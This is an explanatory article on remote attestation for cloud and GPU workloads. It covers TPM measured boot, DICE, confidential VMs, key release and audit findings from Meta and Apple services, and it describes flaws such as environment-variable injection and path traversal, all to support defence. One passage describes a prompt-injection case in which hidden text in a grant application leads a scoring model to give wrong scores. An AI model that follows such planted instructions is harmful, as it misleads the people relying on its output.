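# Remote attestation for cloud workloads and GPU clusters

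## How a remote machine proves what software it started

Remote attestation lets one computer show another, over a network, which software it started. Hardware inside the first computer records each piece of software as it loads, then signs the record. The second computer checks the signature and compares the record with a list of software it accepts. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the standards for much of this hardware. Its *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* gives the aim as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software that nobody has modified without permission. Companies have long used attestation on their own laptops and routers. Cloud customers have a harder task because the machines they need to check belong to somebody else.

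A company that wants to run its AI model on a rented server has to send the server the model's weights, the secret numbers that training produced. It cannot take the weights back once it has sent them, so it has to check the server first. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar use of attestation, in which a manufacturer wants to protect a machine learning model inside devices that its customers own. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to a device that has passed a check. Most of the field's vocabulary follows this document, also known as RFC 9334, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.

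Evidence of what software a server is running has to come from a part of the machine that the running software cannot alter, and the company has to be able to verify remotely that the evidence came from that part. If the company simply logged in and asked, the answer would come from software on the server, which an attacker could have altered to return any answer. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. The paper is about routers and switches, but servers use the same mechanism.

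A server's software can run to gigabytes, so a company checking the server compares hashes instead of downloading all of it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice), and nobody can in practice find two different files that produce the same number. A hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded before it runs, is called a *measurement*.

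Anyone could produce a list of measurements, so the chip signs it with a private key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one bit of the list has changed. But the provider could generate its own key pair and sign any list it wanted, so the company also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a real chip. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a chip it made. Usually the maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the chip's certificate. The company stores only the root key and uses it to verify the chain of certificates for any of the maker's chips.

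A server could still boot cleanly in March, save the signed record, and send it again in June, after somebody has replaced the software. To prevent this, the company's side first sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it along with the measurements. A record saved in March cannot contain a nonce generated in June, so the company's side can tell that the record is old.

### Who sends what to whom

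In the IETF architecture, the machine being examined is the *attester*, and its signed statement is *evidence*. A *verifier* checks the evidence and issues an attestation result, and the *relying party* acts on that result. Here the server is the attester and the company is the relying party. The verifier might be a program on the company's own computers, or a service run by the chip maker, the cloud provider or another business.

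The verifier needs material from others to judge evidence. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the hardware with certificates. A reference value provider supplies *reference values*, the measurements that approved software should produce. The verifier's owner sets the rules for weighing evidence, and the relying party has its own rules for acting on the result. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can edit those rules, the endorsements or the reference values has compromised the whole process, even if the hardware is sound.

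Evidence differs between vendors and devices, and reading it takes specialised code. A separate verifier can convert it into a signed result in a common format, so the relying party needs a trust relationship with one organisation instead of a dozen manufacturers. However, a dishonest verifier can approve any evidence. A company that rents machines from a provider and also relies on the provider's verifier gains protection against outside attackers but little against the provider. The company can run the verifier itself or, as the architecture allows, require the verifier to attest to it before accepting any results.

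The messages can travel by two routes. In the *background-check* model, the server asks the company for the AI model's key, and the company replies with a nonce from the verifier. The server returns evidence, which the company forwards to the verifier without having to read it. The verifier sends back a result, and the company releases the key or refuses. In the *passport* model, the server gets the result directly from the verifier, keeps it, and shows it to any relying party that asks, as a traveller shows a passport at each border. This saves work when many parties want to check the same machine, but the result becomes less current over time. For a single release of something valuable, the background check is the more natural fit.

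Nonces are one of three ways to show that evidence is recent. A signed timestamp also works if the attester has a clock that the verifier can trust, but in many protected environments the only clock is outside, under the host's control. Third, a third party can broadcast a new number to everyone at intervals, and evidence that contains the latest number counts as recent. This scales well because no verifier has to remember a nonce for each machine, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make old evidence look current.

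### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard runs first and starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel, which starts everything else. No stage can provide reliable evidence about itself, for the reason already given. The stage before it can provide that evidence because it runs earlier and can read the next stage's code as data. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before handing over control.

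The record needs a safe place. In ordinary memory a malicious kernel could simply overwrite its own entry. PCs and servers keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor separate from the main one, which has between eight and 24 registers, each large enough for one hash. No command writes a chosen value into these registers. Software can only *extend* them:

R_new = H(R_old || measurement)

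H is the hash function, and the two bars join two strings end to end. The TPM appends the new measurement to the register's current value, hashes the result and stores the hash in the same register. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation from the widely used open-source firmware project TianoCore, gives the same equation and states that extending is the only way to change a register.

On a typical server the sequence runs like this:

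1. A reset returns the registers to their starting values, and the processor begins executing a fixed piece of code, the *root of trust for measurement*.
2. That code hashes the main firmware, extends register 0 with the hash, and passes control to the firmware.
3. The firmware measures drivers for add-in cards into register 2 and the bootloader into register 4. Configuration data goes into the odd-numbered register beside each, so that a changed setting does not disturb the value for the code.
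4. The bootloader measures the parts of the operating system it is about to start, into registers 8 and 9 on many Linux machines.
5. The operating system carries on. systemd, the program that starts most other programs on most Linux systems, has its own measurements of the kernel, its configuration and the system's identity, in registers 11 to 15.

Suppose malware has replaced the kernel. The bootloader records the malicious kernel's hash in the register before running it. The malware can extend the register further, but it cannot remove anything, because that would require reversing a hash function. Resetting the register requires a restart, which runs the whole chain again.

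The firmware has to leave some data out of its measurements. TianoCore's rules exclude the system clock, the fan speed, the number of past boots and the serial number. If any of these were included, two identical servers would produce different values, or one server's values would change from one boot to the next, and the verifier would have nothing stable to compare.

Nothing measures the root of trust for measurement because it runs first, so a verifier has to assume that it hasn't been tampered with. Fedorkow and colleagues state that if somebody can subvert the first measurement, none of the later ones can be trusted. The TPM can't protect this first code because it is a passive component that stores what other code sends to it. The protection has to come from something else, such as read-only memory or a check that the processor makes before running the code.

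### A register small enough to work by hand

A simple example can use h(r, m) = (7r + m) mod 101 in place of the hash function. It multiplies the register r by 7, adds the measurement m, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0, and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 30 and 5.

| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
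|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 5 | 12 | 13 | 96 |
| 30, 12, 5 | 30 | 20 | 44 |
| 12, 31, 5 | 12 | 14 | 2 |

The good boot leaves 96 in the register. Swapping the first two components gives 44, so the final value depends on the order of the components as well as their content. Changing the bootloader by just 1, from 30 to 31, gives 2. Because the final value reflects the entire boot history, a verifier that knows the good value can detect either change by checking that one number.

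The toy example provides no real security. After the tampered boot the register holds 2, and malware can change it to 96 by solving 7 × 2 + m = 96 and extending the register with the answer, 82. The tampered machine then shows the same value as a clean one. The register also has only 101 possible values, so about one wrong boot in a hundred would pass by luck. SHA-256 has no algebra to exploit, so the malware would have to try measurements until one produced the right value. That would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

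A weak hash function can also let an attacker prepare two components with the same hash, one harmless and one malicious, get the harmless one onto the approved list, and run the other in its place. Researchers have produced such collisions for SHA-1, the only hash that the older TPM 1.2 supports, but so far not for SHA-256. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

### The log and the quote

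Real boots have many more than three steps. The *PCR Boot Events* page from strongSwan, an open-source networking project, lists 136 entries that went into one Ubuntu machine's registers. A register that has absorbed dozens of entries still holds only one number, so a wrong value doesn't show which entry caused it. The value can also change for harmless reasons. An operating system starts many programs at once, in an order that varies from boot to boot, so the registers that record them may never have a single correct value. The registers that record early firmware do have one, because that firmware does the same things in the same order every time.

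So the machine also keeps an event log, with an entry for each extension that gives the measurement and describes what was measured. The log is stored unsigned in ordinary memory. It doesn't need a signature because a verifier can check it against the registers. The verifier starts from the reset value, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the value in the register. The two won't match if somebody has deleted, altered or reordered an entry. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* likewise describes the log as richer in information but untrustworthy alone, with the registers used to validate it.

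To report its registers, the TPM signs a *quote* with an attestation key that exists only inside it. The quote includes the verifier's nonce. As the tutorial *TPM2 Quote* points out, a TPM 2.0 quote also includes a hash of the requested registers' current values, but not the values themselves. The machine sends those separately, unsigned, and the verifier recomputes the hash, which won't match the signed one if any value is false.

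With the quote, the log and the certificate in hand, the verifier works through a series of checks, any one of which can sink the machine:

1. Does the certificate chain lead to a manufacturer's root key that the verifier already holds?
2. Is the signature on the quote correct?
3. Does the quote contain the nonce the verifier sent, and did it arrive soon enough afterwards?
4. Does replaying the log give the signed register values?
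5. Do the log entries that matter match reference values, and does the policy allow the rest?

The fifth check takes most of the labour. In *Remote Attestation*, the practitioner Wisehart (2026) calls measuring every boot step on every machine in an organisation a tremendous undertaking, because it involves how the organisation builds and distributes its firmware and kernels.

A correct nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in the quote may be old. A server that has been up for 200 days will return a fresh quote about a boot that happened 200 days ago. If an attacker broke into the running kernel on day 150 through a bug in approved code, the registers still show the approved kernel, because that is what started. Linux can keep measuring programs as it launches them, which narrows the gap, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of software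 already in memory to researchers. Wisehart assigns attacks after boot to other security tools. Attestation at boot can at least prove that those tools started.

### Secure boot is something else

Most computers also have *secure boot*, which people often confuse with measured boot. Secure boot controls whether code may run. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the process. The firmware holds one database of allowed certificates and hashes and another of forbidden ones. Before running a boot program, it checks the forbidden database and blocks the program if it finds a match. Otherwise, it runs the program only if it finds a match in the allowed database.

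All of this happens inside the machine. According to the NSA guidance, secure boot cannot attest its state to an outsider. An administrator can query it with commands, but the answers come from the machine's own software and can be wrong. Machines infected with BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, kept indicating that secure boot was active and enforcing even though it had lost access to both databases from the bootloader onwards.

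Unlike secure boot, measured boot blocks nothing. A machine with measured boot will start malware and record that it did. The record has an effect only if somebody reads it and withholds something as a result. That is enough for the company with the model, because it holds what the server needs. Measured boot also allows stricter checks than secure boot. A driver with a valid signature from a recognised vendor passes secure boot even if it is malicious or full of security holes, whereas a verifier with a strict list rejects anything that isn't on it. The two work well together because the firmware measures the secure boot databases into register 7, so a quote that covers this register lets an outsider see which rules were in force. The NSA cautions administrators that a working TPM doesn't mean secure boot is switched on.

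### Where the signing key comes from

All of this depends on keeping the private half of the attestation key secret. Anyone with a copy can use any computer to sign whatever measurements they choose, and no verifier could detect the forgery.

A TPM leaves the factory with an *endorsement key*, whose private half stays in the chip, and a manufacturer's certificate for that key. In the usual design, the endorsement key can only decrypt, so the TPM generates a separate attestation key to sign quotes. The attestation key is restricted so that it won't sign arbitrary data supplied by the caller. Without this restriction, malware on the machine could write a false quote, ask the TPM to sign it as ordinary data, and get back a valid signature.

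The manufacturer's certificate covers only the endorsement key, so the verifier needs proof that the attestation key is in the same chip. It sends the TPM a challenge, which is a secret encrypted under the public endorsement key and tied to the attestation key. The TPM decrypts the secret and releases it only if that attestation key is one of its own. Once the verifier receives the correct secret, it can issue a certificate for the attestation key and skip the challenge next time. Network equipment often doesn't need the challenge, because before shipping, the manufacturer installs certificates containing the device's serial number for both an identity key and an attestation key.

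The factory is a weak point in either arrangement. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish keys that a machine on the production line generates and copies into the chip from keys that the chip generates itself. In the first case, the private key exists outside the chip for a while, so the generator, the path to the chip and perhaps the whole building need guarding. In the second, only the public key leaves the chip, but the factory must still make sure that the key it certifies came from that chip and wasn't substituted by someone.

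#### Keys made from the firmware itself

Many components have no TPM, but their designers can use a neater method, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies it. A TPM signs its measurements with a separate key to produce a quote, whereas DICE uses the measurement to derive the key itself.

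Each chip holds a random secret, the unique device secret or UDS. At reset, a small piece of trusted hardware or code, the DICE itself, has sole access to it. The DICE hashes the first code that will run after it and computes

CDI = H(UDS || H(first code))

or, with better protection for the secret, HMAC(UDS, H(first code)), where HMAC is a standard way of hashing with a key. The result is the compound device identifier, or CDI. The DICE then shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset, wipes any traces from memory, and hands the CDI to the code it has just measured. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* makes it an absolute rule that software anyone can change must never have access to the hardware secret.

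The first code uses the CDI as the seed for a key pair. A chip produces the same key pair at every start unless its firmware changes, in which case the new pair is unrelated to the old one. Malicious firmware can't compute the old key pair because it can't read the UDS by the time it runs. If the manufacturer has certified the public key that goes with approved firmware, a valid signature by this key proves both which chip signed and that it started the approved firmware. The verifier can check the signature without seeing the CDI.

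Later stages follow the same pattern. According to slides on DICE for virtual machines from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of Linux developers, each layer measures the next, certifies the next layer's key, and clears its own private keys before handing over control. A compromised kernel therefore can't use the bootloader's key to certify false measurements. The *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a Trusted Computing Group draft out for public comment, defines extra certificate fields for the measurements, so a verifier reading up the certificate chain learns both the machine's identity and what software it started.

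A security patch to the first code changes the CDI and therefore the chip's identity, so the manufacturer has to arrange a certificate for the new key. A manufacturer that wants stable identities can put the first code in read-only memory and keep all changeable software later in the chain. A change to the DICE itself can leave the CDI unchanged, because nothing measures the DICE. If the manufacturer can update the DICE in the field, the customer is relying on the security of the manufacturer's update process.

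### Keeping the operator out

The TPM came out of the trusted computing efforts of the late 1990s, when a group of large computer companies formed the alliance that became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. ISO/IEC made it an international standard in 2009 with *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 1* and its companion parts. The NSA dates the addition of secure boot to the PC firmware specification to 2006. Windows 8, released in 2012, brought both secure and measured boot to ordinary PCs, according to Microsoft's *Windows 8* documentation. In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* announced a TPM specification that adds attestation keys designed to withstand quantum computers.

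For most of that history, the machine's owner was on the verifier's side. Businesses checked their own laptops, and network operators checked their own routers. Cloud providers use measured boot this way too. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains how the company checks its Azure servers before trusting them. Customers benefit indirectly, but the provider is both the attester's owner and the verifier, and our company is worried about the provider, a rogue employee there, or an intruder with an employee's access.

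Plain measured boot does little to address this worry, even if the provider passes every quote along. Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines, and several share one physical server under a *hypervisor*, the program that divides the processor and memory among them. In an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A quote that passes every check can prove that the server runs the genuine, current, approved hypervisor, but that hypervisor still gives the provider's administrators a way to read the weights. Garcia-Tobin and Knight write in *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* that, for platforms in general, attestation can establish a platform's integrity without giving much confidence that its privileged software stays out of the customer's workload.

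A virtual machine's TPM is usually a virtual one. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) notes that a virtual TPM is software, typically inside the hypervisor. When it runs there, the party the customer wants to check can reach its keys and registers.

The company needs hardware that blocks the operator's access, and attestation that this hardware is present and switched on. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is an area that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor and the operating system. Early designs protected single applications or a small secure area of a phone. A *confidential VM*, the form that cloud providers mostly sell, puts an entire virtual machine inside a TEE, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes.

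In Arm's design, which Garcia-Tobin and Knight helped to build or document, the processor isolates virtual machines using a table that assigns every page of memory to a "world": one for ordinary software, one for the platform's own security functions, and one for protected virtual machines. The hardware checks this table on every memory access and returns an error if the hypervisor tries to reach a page that belongs to a protected machine. Memory accesses by devices go through the same check. The hardware also encrypts memory and clears it before the next user gets it. The hypervisor can still create and destroy virtual machines and decide how much memory and processor time each one gets, but it can no longer read the memory of protected ones.

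A protected machine has a smaller *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. On an ordinary server, this includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system, and the customer must also trust everyone with an administrator's password. For a protected machine on Arm, it includes only the hardware, two small pieces of firmware whose source code is open to inspection, and whatever the customer puts inside the machine.

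For a confidential VM, the processor or its security firmware measures the initial contents as the host loads them into memory. The evidence describes both the platform and the VM, and is signed with a key rooted in the processor, which the hypervisor cannot access. A provider can still start an altered image, but the measurement will not match the expected value, and the company using the VM will not release its key. Inside the VM, the bootloader and kernel can then continue the chain of measurements much as they would on a physical server.

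The host can still stop the virtual machine or starve it of CPU time. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) also warns of side channels, in which a malicious host infers secrets from indirect signs of what the protected machine is doing. People with physical access to the hardware have other methods of attack. AI models raise a further problem because their work also runs on a GPU. If the TEE covers only the CPU, the model's weights would travel to the GPU unencrypted.

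Even a perfect TEE doesn't protect the model if the software inside it misbehaves. A measurement identifies a program by its hash but doesn't show what the program does, such as whether it secretly copies the weights to an outside address. The Trusted Computing Group article describes a government forcing a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. The evidence is genuine and the measurement matches the provider's list, but the customer still can't tell whether the build is safe because nobody independent has reviewed its code.

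## How software becomes approved, and how secrets reach it

According to the Trusted Computing Group, a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit or published code. So before our company releases the key to its AI model, someone has to decide which measurements to accept and on what grounds. If the company wrote all the software on the rented server, it can compile the image itself, compute the measurement and store it as the reference value, but usually other people wrote most of that software.

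### From source code to a reference value

The reference value for a confidential VM usually depends on more than one file. On AMD processors, the chip hashes the memory pages that hold the starting image, along with some data about those pages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes how this works in a system that runs AI features such as message summaries inside confidential VMs so that Meta can't read the messages. In that system, the hash covers the firmware, the kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's command line. To get a reference value, someone has to run a program that repeats the chip's calculation on the same inputs. Changing one word on the command line changes the value, so a verifier can detect an added option that switches off a security feature.

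A reviewer who has read the source code also needs to know that the image came from it. Compiling the same source twice often produces different bytes, because build tools write timestamps, folder names and other local details into their output. In a *reproducible build*, the developers remove these differences and fix the version of every tool, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same image and hash. The reviewer can then derive the reference value without trusting the developer's build server. A malicious compiler could still insert the same backdoor into everyone's copy, and the hashes would still match. Distrust, a firm that works on an operating system for TEEs, therefore wants developers to build the compiler and other tools from source too. It describes this practice and reproducible builds together as "the missing link" in attestation.

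Large services often fall short of this. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's images from public sources. The auditors recommended that Meta still publish source code, which shows researchers what the software is supposed to do, and make the components reproducible one at a time.

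Developers who keep their source private can publish a *signed manifest*, a file that lists the reference values for each release. NVIDIA does this for GPU firmware and drivers with its Reference Integrity Manifests. The signature shows who published the values and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show what the code does.

A dishonest developer could also sign a special build for one victim and give everyone else the normal one. A *transparency log* makes this hard to hide. It is a public list that only grows, and the verifier rejects any measurement that isn't on it. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which lets a verifier check one entry without downloading the rest. Suppose a log holds eight releases. The operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8, hashes neighbouring pairs to get h12, h34 and so on, and keeps combining until one root hash remains, which it signs. To prove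 that release 3 is in the log, the operator sends h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier already has h3 and computes:

h34 = H(h3 || h4)

h1234 = H(h12 || h34)

root = H(h1234 || h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, release 3 is in the log. This proof needs only 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. A similar proof shows that a new root includes everything under an older one, so an operator who deletes an entry can't give a valid proof to anyone who kept the old root.

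The operator could still keep two logs, one for the victim and one for researchers. To detect this, outsiders have to compare the roots they receive, or independent witnesses have to sign each root. There is also no requirement that anyone read the log. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges this, but points out that a log stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and then hiding it. The victim may learn of the build only after the harm is done, but the developer has to consider the risk of being caught.

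Somebody still has to read the code, and the Trusted Computing Group suggests that one audit could serve all of a vendor's customers. The audit of Meta's Private Processing took six consultants 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025 and produced 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Meta now releases a new base image about once a week, so the image the auditors examined is long out of use. Their conclusions apply to the current image only if someone competent has reviewed the changes since.

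### Approving a hash or approving a signer

A verifier can keep a list of exact hashes, or it can accept anything signed by a particular key. With exact hashes, only builds that someone has approved can pass, but every verifier needs a new value before each update is rolled out. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for running protected containers on its GPUs, tells operators to register the image's hash before any production key release. If an operator forgets, newly patched machines will restart and fail to get their keys. This upkeep is one reason critics doubt that attestation works in large organisations. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog that otherwise supports confidential computing, says the supporting infrastructure "does not work at scale".

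Approving a signer avoids this work. A new release passes as soon as the developer signs it, but so does a malicious build signed by an insider or by someone who stole the key. Old releases with known security holes also keep their valid signatures. In a *rollback* attack, a malicious host starts one of these releases, lets it pass attestation and collect the secret, and then breaks in through the hole. A list of exact hashes has the same weakness if nobody deletes the old values.

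| | Exact hash | Signer | Signer plus public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new release | Fails until every verifier has its hash | Passes at once | Passes once it is in the log |
| An old, vulnerable release | Passes until someone deletes its hash | Passes unless the verifier sets a minimum version | Passes until it expires or someone revokes it |
| A build signed with a stolen key | Fails | Passes | Passes only if it is also in the log, where others can find it |

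The usual defence against rollback is to require a minimum version number. This works only if the version in the evidence is true, and vulnerable old firmware might report a newer one. AMD's chips derive their signing key from a secret in the chip combined with the firmware versions, so old firmware signs with a different key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the old versions. The protection depends on the verifier comparing the reported version with the one in the certificate. Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app didn't do this, and so did not effectively enforce minimum patch levels. Meta fixed the problem before launch.

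In Meta's scheme, approval of a base image expires after some weeks and approval of a model after some months, roughly in line with how often the company replaces each. To correct mistakes sooner, Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours. Each signature on the list lasts 24 hours, and the app refuses a server whose software is on the list or that can't show a current one. To prevent a host from defeating expiry by setting the VM's clock back, the VM takes the time from an authenticated network source when it starts, then counts forward with a processor counter that the hypervisor can't influence. The app also sends its own time and minimum firmware versions with each request, and the server uses whichever values are stricter.

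Revocation can stop future key releases, but it can't take back a key that a vulnerable machine already has. A disk's owner can change the key and encrypt the data again, but that doesn't protect model weights that somebody has already copied.

### Releasing a key, step by step

Many organisations have confidential VMs but don't check them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) puts these organisations at its first level, where the servers have the protection switched on. At the second level, the systems that hand out keys and sensitive data require evidence first. One such system is a *key broker*, which stores secrets, each with a policy, and releases a secret only to a machine whose evidence satisfies that policy.

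The secret can't be inside the starting image, since the host loads that image and can read it. So the VM starts without any secrets and has to earn them:

1. The host loads a small image, and the processor measures it. The measurement covers the firmware, kernel, initial file system and command line. It covers nothing on the disk.
2. The software in the image generates a key pair. The private half stays in encrypted memory, out of the host's reach.
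3. The VM asks the processor for evidence and supplies a hash of the new public key and the broker's nonce. The processor signs these along with the measurement, so the evidence now covers the key pair as well as the image.
4. The broker checks the evidence and encrypts the disk key or model key with that public key. Only the VM that holds the private half can read the reply, even if the host carries the message.
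5. The VM decrypts the secret and uses it to open the disk or the model file.
6. The measured software checks everything else before using it. A program loaded at this stage is covered only if an earlier, measured program checks its hash or signature.

The disk in the last step can be far larger than the image. For a read-only disk, the developer builds a Merkle tree over its blocks and puts the 32-byte root hash in the measured image, so the launch measurement covers many gigabytes of disk. The kernel checks each block against the root hash when reading it and returns an error if the host has changed the block. Meta's initial file system, for example, contains a SHA-256 hash of the main file system, which holds the program that checks the application containers (packages of an application with the files it needs).

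A disk that the VM writes to has no fixed hash. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (Vara Larsen, 2026) describes a VM that encrypts its disk at first boot with a random key, which the broker generates and keeps. On later boots, the broker returns the key after verifying the VM's identity. This stops the host from reading the disk, but ordinary disk encryption doesn't stop the host from substituting an older copy, which decrypts with the same key. To detect a substitution, the VM needs an outside record of which copy is the latest.

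Controlling access to secrets is harder when one VM runs several applications. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* starts from a case close to our company's, in which a developer licenses a costly model to a customer and wants to keep the customer from copying it. Confidential AI uses Kubernetes, which distributes containers over many machines, and each confidential VM is one of those machines. The launch measurement covers the VM but none of the containers that start later, because nobody knows at launch which ones they will be. Two containers on the same machine therefore have identical evidence, and under a policy based on the launch measurement alone, either could fetch the other's secrets. The customer also controls the Kubernetes management software, so the broker can't rely on it to identify the container requesting a secret. Confidential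 AI therefore gives each workload its own identity and binds that identity into the evidence. The broker then refuses the key to a different container image or to the right image started with different arguments.

NVIDIA's checklist includes tests that should fail. The operator tries using a modified image, a GPU outside confidential mode, out-of-date certificates and the wrong container runtime, and tries to open a command line inside a running container. These tests are needed to distinguish a system that releases the key only after receiving correct evidence from one that releases it to everybody, since both would pass the ordinary tests.

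### Where an unmeasured file breaks the chain

The measured software has to check every input that could change its behaviour, including scripts and settings. Auditors keep finding inputs that developers missed. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports a high-severity flaw that let an attacker compromise a VM by injecting environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load the library it names, so an attacker who can set it can run code inside an approved program without changing the program's hash.

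Another high-severity finding concerned ACPI tables, which firmware uses to describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs. Intel warns in its security specification for Linux guests that a malicious table could give the host control of the guest's kernel. On Intel's confidential VMs, the tables go into the attestation registers, so a verifier can detect a change if it knows which tables to expect. Hess and colleagues report that Meta fixed both flaws. They took the flaws as a sign of how hard it is to defend a VM against its own hypervisor.

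Apple had a similar problem in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a Sentry researcher found the flaw, which earned him $150,000 from Apple. The first program to run on a starting server, with full administrator rights, reads a configuration and downloads the software bundles it lists. The program didn't check file names when it unpacked certain archives, so an attacker could write a file anywhere on the data volume by putting enough "../" steps in its name. A hash check on each bundle would have caught a malicious archive, but the hash was optional, and an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. The function meant to validate this part of the configuration was empty in Apple's published source. In Apple's research simulator, rather than on a live server, the researcher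 used the flaw to send telemetry, including data about AI requests, to his own machine. The attack requires control of the configuration.

Measuring every setting isn't practical either, because some change often and each change would need a new reference value. Cocoon, a system that runs AI workloads in Intel confidential VMs, measures worker settings and the start-up script but leaves out a folder of runtime variables and network addresses. Its documentation, *TDX and Guest Images*, states that the files in this folder "cannot affect security or correctness". That may well be true, but a reviewer can't confirm it from the attestation evidence and has to trace what the measured code does with each of those values.

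### After the software has loaded

An attacker who breaks into running software, like the one on day 150, leaves the measurements unchanged and can use the key already in memory.

Some data files can also run code. Trail of Bits noted that Meta's servers stored and loaded models as pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens it. The auditors rated this as informational, but it matters for approval because Meta lets researchers inspect its programs while keeping its models private, on the understanding that private files can't cause arbitrary code to run. A pickle file could do so without any change to the programs that researchers see.

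Language models make code and data even harder to separate, because they can follow instructions in the text they read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers an agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text or in a file's metadata. If the model followed it, the score would be wrong even though every hash matched. The proposed system strips hidden content, screens for suspicious text and records what it finds, but Bicakci treats defence against such instructions as an open problem.

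If the evidence covers only the program that runs the model, the operator can swap in different weights, perhaps a cheaper model or one with altered behaviour, and the evidence will look the same. Hashing the weights as well fixes this, but it takes time. A processor core that hashes 2 GB a second needs about four minutes for a 500 GB model, though a Merkle tree lets many cores share the work. Bicakci's design measures the model together with the scoring rubric and prompt template, and signs a record that links them to the application and the result. An auditor could then check that the agency used the model it declared, but not whether that model scores fairly. Trail of Bits found a low-severity flaw in how Meta hashed private files, since fixed, in which the hashes didn't preserve the file structure.

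Some systems partly close the gap between loading and running. Intel's confidential VMs have runtime registers, which software can extend after launch by the same rule as a TPM's. Cocoon records its configuration in one of them. AMD's evidence has no equivalent, so Meta uses a measured program, the attestation agent, to check each container and put a hash of the results into the evidence. The processor attests to the agent, which in turn attests to the containers. If an attacker takes over the agent, its later statements can't be trusted. A runtime register would at least preserve the entries made before the break-in.

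Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture measures programs as it launches them and can cover other files too. It catches a new program on the disk, but the verifier needs reference values for every file the machine might legitimately use. An exploit that works entirely in memory never opens a new file, so it leaves no entry in the measurement log.

Requesting evidence repeatedly helps little if each report only repeats the launch measurement. New evidence is useful if it includes runtime registers, or if the verifier's rules have changed so that a release that passed yesterday has now expired. Regular restarts help more because they remove an intruder whose code exists only in memory, though the intruder could break in again. Meta produces new evidence for every session and restarts all its VMs regularly.

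Apple instead tries to keep new code from running. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the design, a security processor loads the list of permitted code at startup, and nothing can add to the list until the server restarts. The servers have no remote command line or debugging tools, and they can't compile new code while running. Each restart also discards the encryption keys for the data volume, so files written earlier become unreadable. An attacker would have to misuse code already on the server, which is harder than adding new code but, as Sentry showed, still possible.

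### Services whose users did not write the code

Our company can choose the software that receives its model, but someone who asks a phone to summarise messages can't choose the software that receives them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that for such a user, proof that the code is unaltered could guarantee either privacy or that the service keeps all their data, depending on what the code does. Ordinary users won't read the code, so the phone does the checking for them and experts inspect the software it accepts.

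An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out first. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it, although Apple couldn't remove its log entry undetected.

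Outsiders can inspect more of Apple's service than of the others. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says that since October 2024 anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to check the log, download each release, and run, modify and debug it in the simulator. Apple publishes the source code of some security-critical parts, including the code that creates and checks the evidence, and pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The archive flaw was found with these tools, which is good evidence that inspection by outsiders works. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, Apple's guide for researchers also lists the services that read settings that can be changed at run time.

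Apple also pays for audits of how it prepares the servers. *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes a report by the accountants Ernst & Young for the year to April 2026. Apple states that these audits do not cover the AI services themselves.

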